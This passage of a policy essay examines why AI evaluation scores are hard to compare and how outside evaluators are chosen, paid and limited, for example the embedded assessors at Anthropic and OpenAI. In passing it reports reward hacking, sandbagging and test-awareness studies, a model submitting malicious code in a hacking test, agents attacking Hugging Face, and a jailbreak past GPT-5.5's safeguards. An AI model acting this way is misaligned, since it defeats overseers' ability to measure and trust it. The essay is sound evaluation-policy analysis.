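| Version of the test | New tasks may be harder, and a model may have seen old ones in training |
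| Model checkpoint | The saved version that the evaluator tested may differ from the one the company releases |
| Instructions and tools | A model that can't run code or keep notes may fail a task it could otherwise do |
| Attempts per task | More attempts give more chances to succeed |
| Computing budget | A model that can work for longer often gets further |
| Safeguards on or off | A refusal looks like a failure even when the model has the ability |
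| Scoring method | One scorer may accept a shortcut that another disallows |
| Elicitation effort | A tester with more time and skill gets more out of the model |

Some of these look minor but can change a result a great deal. OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluators, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), collects several cases. In one, the AI Security Institute raised the computing budget for simulated network attacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget.

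Scoring had a similar effect on METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. METR measures the length of task a model can complete, based on how long a human would need. Its first estimate was about 13 hours, but reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, or exploiting a shortcut in the task or its scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours. If a developer's limit had been eight hours, the model would have been judged over the limit unless someone had checked the records.

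Scoring rules that are strict on an ordinary test can be lenient on a safety test. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs reasoning tests, counts a task as wrong if the model didn't produce the full output. On a test of dangerous abilities, where a low score is a pass, the same rule would count a crash in the model's favor. Refusals cause the same problem. If a model solves four of 100 tasks and refuses 60, it scores 4%, but it solved 10% of the tasks it attempted.

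The checkpoint is probably the hardest item for an outsider to confirm. A developer may keep adjusting a model until release, and an evaluator who tests it over the internet can't see which version is answering. Repeating some of the tasks on the released model would at least reveal a large change.

### One attempt or ten

Suppose two developers test the same model on the same hacking tasks, and each passes any model that scores below 5%. The model succeeds on 2% of single attempts. The first developer allows one attempt per task, so the expected score is 2% and the model should pass. The second allows ten independent attempts and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. If every task is equally hard, the expected score is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, and the model should fail. Even three attempts would push the expected score above 5%, since 1 − 0.98³ is about 5.9%.

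As with Alder's puzzles, repeated attempts raise the score less if the model fails some tasks every time. If a report gives the number of attempts and successes for each task, readers can estimate the score under either rule.

Averaging the results of ten runs, by contrast, leaves the expected score at 2% and only reduces the role of luck. Luck matters most near the limit. A model that succeeds 6% of the time should fail, but on a single run of 40 equally hard tasks it has about a 30% chance of passing by solving no more than one. Averaging ten runs cuts that chance to about 17%.

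The right number of attempts depends on the attack. An attacker whose first mistake will trigger an alarm may get only one, while someone looking for a flaw in a program on their own computer can try thousands of times unnoticed. For repeated attempts, OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost of each success. At $5 an attempt, a 2% success rate means an average of 50 attempts, or $250, per success, which many criminals could afford.

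### Changing setups between releases

Even one company's scores may not be comparable over time. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems that developers long used to report coding ability. Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of them and gave it three tools, including one for planning. For Claude 4, it used all 500, dropped the planning tool and turned off reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering. It turned reasoning on for Claude Opus 4.6. It averaged five runs for Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6 and five again for Opus 4.7. OpenAI has used 477 of the problems since o3-mini, whose score was an average of four runs. Google averaged ten runs for Gemini 3.

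Some of these differences matter less than they seem to. The number of runs averaged affects only the noise in a score, and missing problems can change the score only by a limited amount. A model that solves 70% of 477 problems would score between 66.8% and 71.4% on all 500, depending on how it did on the missing 23. That could change the order of two close competitors but wouldn't make a weak model look strong. Adding a tool or turning on reasoning has no such limit on its effect, which can be measured only by running the model both ways.

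A team can make changes like these in good faith. If it loses several runs to a server fault just before a launch, it may well average the rest instead of starting again. A safety standard has to account for this, because evaluations before release are run under the same deadline.

### The same two models in a different order

ARC Prize's test ARC-AGI-3 measures reasoning ability, not safety, but it has the best public record of how a test setup can affect scores. The model plays unfamiliar puzzle games with no stated rules or goal. A score of 100% means the model finished every level in no more moves than a human baseline.

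In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what OpenAI found when it investigated. ARC Prize's setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. The setup also dropped the oldest part of the record once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead, as its own products do, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about one-sixth as much.

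ARC Prize replied that it kept the comparison fair by using a standard approach with no provider-specific settings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI and ARC Prize also disagreed about whether ARC Prize had reached OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If it had, the models ran under different conditions in a nominally identical setup.

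In ARC Prize's own setup, Sol scored 13.3% on public games and 7.8% on semi-private ones. The semi-private games may be harder, or models may have benefited from material about the public ones. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that, to reduce this second risk in its earlier tests, ARC Prize reported record scores only on tasks it had not published.

Outside researchers got a much higher score with the same model. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Sol write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and use it to plan. Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. Some of the gain may have come from retries, because the researchers reran any game on which Sol scored below 80, using a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result.

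When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it in two ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% on the standard setup, where a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. An adapted setup, which preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations, raised the best score to 99.9%. Scores on the standard setup ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, while scores on the adapted setup never fell below 96.7%.

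OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the score as 99.9%. Press reports then compared this with Sol's 7.8% as if both scores came from the same setup. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* counts the outlet's own coverage among those reports.

In November the choice of setup reversed the order of two leading models.

| Setup | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) |
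|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.3% | 79% |
| Adapted to the model | 100% | 97.72% |

The lower row comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model without naming the setup. Fable's 97.72% presumably comes from an adapted setup, since its standard score was 79%. The standard scores appear in two reviews by Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

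If these games measured a dangerous ability and the limit were 75%, Astra would pass and Fable would fail on the standard setup, but both would fail on the adapted one. A regulator who compared Astra's standard score with Fable's adapted score would see a 27-point gap, mostly due to the setup.

### An identical setup or the best one for each model

Using an identical setup removes one source of difference, but that setup can still suit some models better than others. Sol did badly partly because OpenAI had trained it to keep its reasoning, which the standard setup discarded. Tailoring the setup to each model fixes this, but the score then also depends on the effort and skill that went into the tailoring.

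This is a bigger problem for safety tests, where a model passes by scoring low. OpenAI had good commercial reasons to find out why Sol scored 7.8% on a test of general reasoning. If the games had been hacking tasks with a limit of 10%, Sol would have passed with the same score, and the company would have gained nothing by looking for the two settings.

One approach is to use the same setup for every model and accept that it will understate what some can do. METR mostly does this for its task-length estimates. Within each batch of results, it uses the same tasks, scoring method and small set of agent programs, which run the model and give it tools. When METR added tasks and switched software, it announced the change and retested models. A fixed setup is good for comparing models or following a trend, but a low score may still reflect the agent program more than the model.

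Another answer is to let evaluators make their best effort within a fixed budget. Each model might get 80 hours of specialists' time and $20,000 of computing. The specialists would need separate practice tasks, because adjusting the setup on the scored tasks overstates what a model can do. The AI Security Institute keeps the two sets apart for this reason. A fixed budget doesn't guarantee equal skill, since a team that has worked with OpenAI's models for a year will probably get more out of them than out of Anthropic's. Developers could reduce this gap by advising evaluators on how to get the best from their models, as OpenAI says it does. But the evaluator should test that advice against other methods, because a developer hoping for a low score has little reason to give good advice.

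OpenAI proposes choosing the test setup to fit the claim it is meant to support. To compare models, evaluators should use the same tasks, scoring and budget for every model, with either one shared setup or a fixed set of setups chosen in advance. To find out how much a model can do, they should use the strongest credible setup, and if the score is still rising when they stop, they should report it as a lower bound. To test safeguards, they should use the strongest attack a realistic adversary could mount. The AI Security Institute did something like this with GPT-5.5. Its specialists found a way past the safeguards that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, then built software to apply it automatically throughout long conversations. If an evaluator tested another model's safeguards only with simple prompts, they could look stronger than GPT-5.5's even if they weren't.

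OpenAI's advice is mostly sound, but the company has an interest in some of it. For comparing coding agents, it suggests its own open-source program, Codex CLI, as a possible shared setup. Competitors' models would then be compared with OpenAI's in OpenAI's own software. A neutral evaluator could choose a program that no competing developer controls, or try several and publish all the results.

ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score and labels them. A safety pass should depend on the best-effort score, because a determined attacker won't stick to a standard setup. Comparing that score with the standard one helps evaluators judge how hard a developer tried. Tailoring added about 30 points to GPT-6.2 Astra's score and about 19 to Fable's. If a developer's best effort on a dangerous task added only one point, an evaluator should ask what the developer had tried, although the standard setup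 might already suit that model.

Reporting results from both setups costs more. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six reasoning settings on each setup, and the listed costs of the 12 runs add up to about $358,500. Evaluators could save money by running most settings on a small sample of tasks and only the strongest setting on the full test.

Comparisons between models and people need the same care. In a separate experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code, and Astra built maze solvers and other tools for each game. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treated the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools. In safety tests, the AI Security Institute has to decide whether its human subjects may use the internet, how much time they get, what expertise they need and whether to reward good performance. If experts get only an hour and no search engine,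 a model could seem to outperform them because of those limits.

### When a model recognises the test

Even with identical setups, equal scores can be misleading if one model recognises the test and changes its behaviour. It might pass a test of dangerous abilities by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging, or pass a test of behaviour by avoiding harmful actions that it would take elsewhere.

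Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies deception by AI models, tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when it understood that high scores might lead its developer to remove knowledge from it or block its release. According to OpenAI, the model still answered almost every question correctly, which suggests that it wasn't holding back. But in 52% of these samples, its reasoning records showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, compared with 0% in the versions without the threat. This suspicion makes the high scores less reassuring than they would be on their own.

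The AI Security Institute encountered the behavioural version of this problem after a hacking test in July 2026, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute replayed the scenario and published its findings in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not reduce the attack rate. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were in a test. Their lower attack rate could therefore reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both, and it is impossible to tell which from the rate alone.

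Suppose two models each attack in 5% of test runs. The first never recognises the test, while the second recognises it in 80% of runs and attacks only in the other 20%. The second model's attack rate in those runs is therefore 5 ÷ 20, or 25%. If real situations resemble the runs where it doesn't recognise the test, it would attack five times as often as the first model, despite having the same score.

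If evaluators can read a model's reasoning, they can report results separately for runs where it shows signs of recognising the test and runs where it doesn't. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo this access since GPT-5. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, and the runs it recognises may differ in other ways, such as being less realistic, but separate results are still much better than a single rate. To compare developers, evaluators also need the same access at each company, because otherwise the most open one could look worst.

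### Reporting checklists and joint tests

OpenAI wants reports on agent evaluations to state the claim, describe the tasks, and identify the model, its reasoning setting, tools and safeguards. They should give the budget, including attempts, tokens, time and cost. Evaluators should explain how they tried to draw out the model's abilities, how they looked for problems such as reward hacking and sandbagging, and how any confirmed cases affected the result. The guidance allows exceptions for security and confidentiality, and does not specify how outsiders should evaluate a model's tendency to misbehave.

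STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, is more specialised. It first covered tests of chemical and biological knowledge, and it comes with a three-page template for developers to fill in. Developers who follow the standard explain how a test relates to a real threat, how they built and scored it, what they did to elicit the model's best performance, how the results compare with a human baseline, and how they interpreted the results. Outsiders can use the same list to find what a developer's report leaves out.

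A checklist can show that two scores aren't comparable, but it can't make them comparable. If one developer reports allowing one attempt and another reports allowing ten, readers still have to recalculate the scores from the results for each task, or someone has to rerun the tests. A shared standard should therefore fix the settings that are easy to keep the same, such as the test version, the scoring rule and the number of attempts, and require developers to disclose the rest. Evaluators also need to keep full records so that others can apply a different scoring rule later.

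Government institutes have tried running tests together. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint exercise of their international network in November 2024, using Meta's Llama 3.1 model. In the second, which Singapore led, participants tested two models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. They used automated graders and human reviewers, and found that the automated graders varied in reliability. They concluded that testers needed translations suited to the local culture, more thorough checks on the graders' instructions and clearer guidelines for the human reviewers. A third exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking. The participants focused on problems with the testing methods rather than on the models' performance.

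These exercises have been more useful for finding out why testers might differ than for setting a margin of error that a regulator could use. To get that margin, several evaluators could independently test the same checkpoint under the shared standard and publish all their scores. If their scores for one model ranged from 3% to 11%, a developer that scored 4% with one evaluator would have weak grounds for claiming to be safer than a competitor that scored 9% with another.

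## Appointing evaluators, paying them and deciding what they see

Before outside evaluators can repeat a developer's tests, someone has to choose the evaluators, pay them, and decide how long they serve, what they may see and who controls their report. A developer that makes all these choices can influence the verdict without changing any scores. British universities make most of these choices for their own outside examiners, and have done so long enough to show where problems arise.

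### Who chooses the examiner

A British department usually finds its own external examiner, and the university confirms the appointment. Academics often ask people they already know, mostly at similar universities. Standards at two groups of universities could therefore diverge while every examiner honestly reports that standards match those they have seen elsewhere. Reviews have warned of "cosy" relationships and of examiners acting as a "critical friend" instead of judging standards. A friend's advice is useful to the department, but a friend will find it harder to report that a third of its first-class degrees should have received a lower classification.

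National criteria exclude the most obvious conflicts of interest. A university should not normally appoint as an examiner its own recent staff or students, anyone with a close personal or contractual relationship with the people who teach the course, or anyone from a department where one of the university's own staff examines a similar course. The department that teaches the course can still pick whichever eligible person it expects to be easiest to work with.

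The two evaluators who judged 20 evidence files in the calibration example show how much a developer can gain from this freedom. Each failed four files, only two of which the other also failed. If a coin toss had decided who judged each file, four files would have failed on average. A developer that could predict which evaluator would be more lenient on each file, and choose that one, would have had only two failures, even though neither evaluator was biased or dishonest.

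Thom Brooks, a professor at Durham, proposes reforming external examining by creating a college that would accredit examiners, allocate them to universities and pay them. Departments could not choose their examiners, who would no longer depend on them for the fee or the next appointment. The college could also require training and calibration, which now depend mostly on goodwill. It would need funding, and academics who now examine as a favour between departments might expect a better fee from a national body.

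Denmark already organises part of this centrally. Each broad field has a national corps of external examiners, appointed for several years at a time. The corps's leadership assigns them to examinations, and they must take part in examinations worth at least a third of a degree's credits. They mark the work together with the student's own teacher instead of checking the marks afterwards. The Danish system is a good precedent for taking the choice of examiner away from the department, but there seems to be little published evidence on whether it makes marking more consistent.

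### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

External examiners' fees are too small to buy a favourable report, and they now cover reading only a sample of the work. The threat of losing a client matters much more to a commercial auditor, whose income depends on fees.

The best causal evidence on appointment and pay comes from factories in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a study conducted with the environmental regulator in the state of Gujarat. The law there required certain industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who sent the readings to the regulator.

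The researchers took 473 plants in two industrial regions and randomly moved about half of them to a different system, which ran for two years from 2009. It changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, set high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- Independent engineers went back to a random selection of plants and repeated the measurements. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
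- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those from the back-checks.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates in the air. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Auditors working under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it wasn't. Some auditors worked under both systems during the same period and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

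Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. A scheme that copied only the central payment might have a much smaller effect. Random assignment also worked partly because Gujarat had many auditors who could all measure the same things. An AI scheme might have only three organisations able to test for biological risks, and two of them might have worked for the developer being evaluated.

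A chimney reading also has a true value that a second engineer can check, whereas nobody can re-measure whether a model's help would be "significant". But much of an AI evaluation can be checked too. A second team can rerun Alder's hacking puzzles on the same checkpoint, or recount how many attempts succeeded. If an evaluator has reported wrong results for eight of the 40 puzzles and a second team reruns five chosen at random, the chance that it picks at least one of the eight is about 69%. Five reruns would cost little, and they would discourage careless work as long as the first evaluator didn't know which puzzles would be rerun.

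### Terms of office and samples

British examiners normally serve for about four years. In the first year they are still learning how the department works. By the fourth they may have made friends there, and they are poorly placed to criticise any changes the department made at their suggestion. A fixed term with a gap before any reappointment is a reasonable compromise, though an AI evaluator might see a dozen models released and replaced in the same period.

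Examiners are limited more by the samples they see than by their terms of appointment. Suppose a department marks 200 essays and puts 20 of them in the wrong class. An examiner who reads 20 essays chosen at random has about an 89% chance of seeing at least one mistake. If only four essays are in the wrong class, the chance falls to about 35%. A sample is therefore fairly good for detecting general leniency but often misses rare errors. These figures don't apply if the department chooses the sample.

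AI evaluators often care most about rare cases. If a model tries to disable its monitoring in four of 200 test runs, that is a serious problem, and an evaluator who read 20 of the records would probably miss it. Unlike external examiners, AI evaluators can use software to search every record, so they don't need to accept samples for lack of time. What they miss will depend more on what the developer lets them search.

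### The embedded evaluators of autumn 2026

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models over the internet. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September.

Anthropic began with METR. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the arrangement on 15 October and named the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The table gives the main terms.

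| Arrangement | Scope | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments by a team of six | Employee-like, with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions; six people for four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information |
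| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Checkpoints, records and monitoring data from that run | METR publishes; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests and many past records | Transluce has editorial control, but can publish nothing about internal-only models |
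| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training by analysing model internals | Its researchers work inside the company | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

All five let the developer choose the evaluator, as in British universities. OpenAI also has to approve the individual Transluce staff. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest as the reasons. These are sensible things to screen for, but a company could use the same power to keep out a difficult person, and outsiders would have trouble telling the difference. A neutral body could do the screening and give the developer a right to object with published reasons.

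The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets five conditions. Evaluators should be independent of the company, and each company should have several with different expertise. They should be open about their methods, findings and access. The company should not be able to retaliate against them, and it should give them the same access as its own highly privileged employees. Several signatories work for organisations that do this kind of evaluation, so they stand to benefit from generous terms, but an outsider would want much the same conditions.

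Both companies seem to do fairly well on the second condition. OpenAI has four organisations with different skills. But the letter also calls for evaluators to share how their conclusions differ, and OpenAI's mostly study different subjects. METR and Apollo both look for misaligned behaviour, though METR concentrates on one training run and Apollo on covert subversion. If one were much more lenient than the other, their reports probably wouldn't reveal it. OpenAI could check this by giving two of the organisations the same question and the same records.

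### Money and personal ties

METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies provide access to their models and tokens to run them. Transluce also takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing, equipment and temporary workspace.

Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic is very different. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies say they each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic also said pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude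 Code.

The open letter rules out evaluators with "other significant commercial business" with the developer, and it is hard to see how Accenture could meet that condition. Accenture has a better case under Anthropic's own criteria, which are that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Even if Accenture received Anthropic's whole $1 billion, at $200 million a year, that would be about 0.3% of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But Faculty, a specialist business within Accenture, will lead the work, and $200 million a year could matter a great deal to the people there. If Accenture builds its own services on Claude, a damaging report would also hurt its own sales.

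Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour. But Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, since the main readers of Goodfire's work will be OpenAI's own researchers. The work may well be useful for safety, but a customer or minister shouldn't count it as an outside check.

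METR has the strictest rule on payment, and still attracts the harshest criticism. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers the question in the title with a flat no, on four grounds:

- **Personal ties.** METR has itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it.
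- **Money.** Tokens are the main thing AI companies sell, so free ones are worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding, through a programme at the RAND Corporation, to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.
- **Size.** METR has about 35 employees, and only some of them evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands.
- **Authority.** Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, which a bank can't do to its regulator.

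The last two are the strongest. Six people can't follow everything that thousands do, however much integrity they have. METR can publish an embarrassing report, but it has no authority to make Anthropic let it back in to write another.

The argument about money is weaker than it looks, because an evaluator has to run the model somehow, and free tokens for that purpose are more like a laboratory letting an inspector use its microscope than like a fee. They would be a problem if METR came to rely on them for its other research. METR also has other support, including commitments of around $71 million that it reported in August for the previous six months. That should make it easier for METR to survive a dispute with one company, although it would help to know how much of the money comes from people with a stake in an AI developer.

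Personal ties are harder to assess. The best answer to concerns about them is that METR has published two reviews that an evaluator seeking only to please its friends would not have written. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, and originally found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

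These findings don't settle the matter, since friendship can also affect which questions people ask, and nobody can see the questions METR left out. Universities already bar examiners who have close personal relationships with the staff concerned. METR could easily apply the same rule to the six people it sends to Anthropic, then publish the result.

### How much the evaluators may see

Altman had promised access like an employee's, but Transluce describes its own access as "not comparable". Transluce can review selected tests, read the models' raw reasoning and request more during its work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant those requests. Apollo can talk to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

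In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees at all, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx wants interviews because employees "tell you what you're missing". An evaluator can only request a document if it knows or guesses that it exists, but someone who worked on a training run might mention a strange result that never reached an official report. A nervous manager might leave the employees most likely to mention such a result off the list of approved interviewees.

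Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, thinks the company is quietly withdrawing the September promise. Mowshowitz agrees that the terms fall well short of that promise, but is glad that OpenAI started the programme without being forced to, and that it has credible partners and covers valuable questions.

OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. This is a fair defence of starting small, but it would be more convincing if OpenAI had said in September that it meant to do so.

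Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closer to the promise, though employee-like access doesn't mean that an evaluator sees everything. METR had already spent 12 August to 29 October assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes METR's access as test scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements, and time with researchers who could explain them. This was more than METR had expected. Anthropic could still decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor got the chance to try the unreleased models itself. Records and interviews may be enough to assess the pace of research, but they wouldn't be enough to judge how those models behave.

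*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, lists seven things for designers to settle: scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure and escalation. It recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter. Transluce's six-week assessment and Apollo's four-month one are far from continuous, though Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller follow-up assessment in early 2027.

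GovAI also wants evaluators to cover at least three areas: how a company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what security controls and permissions those agents have, and whether the models are aligned. OpenAI's four evaluators cover alignment thoroughly and monitoring in part, but none of the announced scopes clearly includes security controls and permissions. This gap is strange because the September promises came after OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

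As a shorter alternative to the seven questions, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which express how much confidence an audit can support. They range from level 1, time-limited audits of particular systems, to level 4, continuous verification that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Transluce's pilot probably belongs near the bottom. METR's work at Anthropic looks somewhat higher, because it covers how the company operates as well as single models. Neither is near level 4, because both evaluators depend on the company they are evaluating to tell them what there is to see.

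A level would work like a degree class and have the same weakness, since two auditors could both claim level 2 but interpret it differently. They would therefore need calibration on the levels as well as on the verdicts. Even so, a minister would learn much more from "no serious problems found, level 1" than from "no serious problems found" alone.

### Who controls the report

Few outsiders read an external examiner's report, but the embedded evaluators have much stronger rights to publish. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can remove the evidence for them.

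METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the first big test of these terms. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

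The case also shows why outsiders need someone to read the private version. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic was less definite and considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR used numbers from that version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. That differs from 2 by far less than the uncertainty in the estimate, since other reasonable assumptions in METR's analysis of test scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. But Anthropic's policy has a threshold at doubled progress, so a reader of the public version would have been more reassured than the company itself was.

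Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made its work harder to check. McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to speed up. This is a serious argument here, because if fast progress is itself the danger, publishing the details could make things worse. But a company could use the same argument to hide almost anything about its research, so someone other than the company should decide when it applies. The open letter would allow redactions to protect intellectual property, security and privacy, but only for a limited time.

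Under OpenAI's terms, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce can't publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although its full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This restriction could matter more than any redaction, because a company may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it, and during that time the public would learn none of Transluce's findings about it.

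Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats "meta-transparency", the right to explain its limits publicly, as an essential part of the agreement. METR and Transluce have similar rights. These rights make a redacted report honest, but readers who know evidence is missing still can't tell what it would have shown.

Developers can also control an evaluation through the timing of its publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the seven principles OpenAI published for outside assessors in September include time to fix findings before publication. Security researchers have long accepted such delays, because announcing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. But publishing a finding that a model is deceptive doesn't help attackers in the same way, and the model could be retired before a delay of a few months ends.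 A scheme could set a short, fixed delay for security flaws and let evaluators publish other findings on their own schedule.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should share as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because most of the claims are too vague to be true or false. Published evidence would let rival companies copy what works and let outside scientists help set standards. It would also let others judge the evaluators, because an evaluator that went easy on a company would have to reveal how little it had examined.

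The third benefit matters most for comparability. If METR says that Alder is safe and Apollo says that Birch is, and both publish only conclusions, nobody can find out whether METR would have passed Birch. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is a useful warning, because an evaluator might have full access to a developer and still give the public nothing it can check. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

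### Two favourable reports

Suppose Alder gives its evaluator employee-like access for a year, and Birch gives another evaluator six weeks with selected records and approved staff. Both evaluators are competent and honest, and both report finding no serious problem.

Before reading the evaluators' reports, a regulator thinks each company has a 20% chance of hiding or overlooking a serious problem. Alder's evaluator would find such a problem 80% of the time, and Birch's 30% of the time. To keep the example simple, neither evaluator ever raises a false alarm.

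| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious problem before the report | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that the evaluator would find it | 80% | 30% |
| Chance of an unfavourable report | 16% | 6% |
| Chance of a serious problem after a favourable report | 4.8% | 14.9% |

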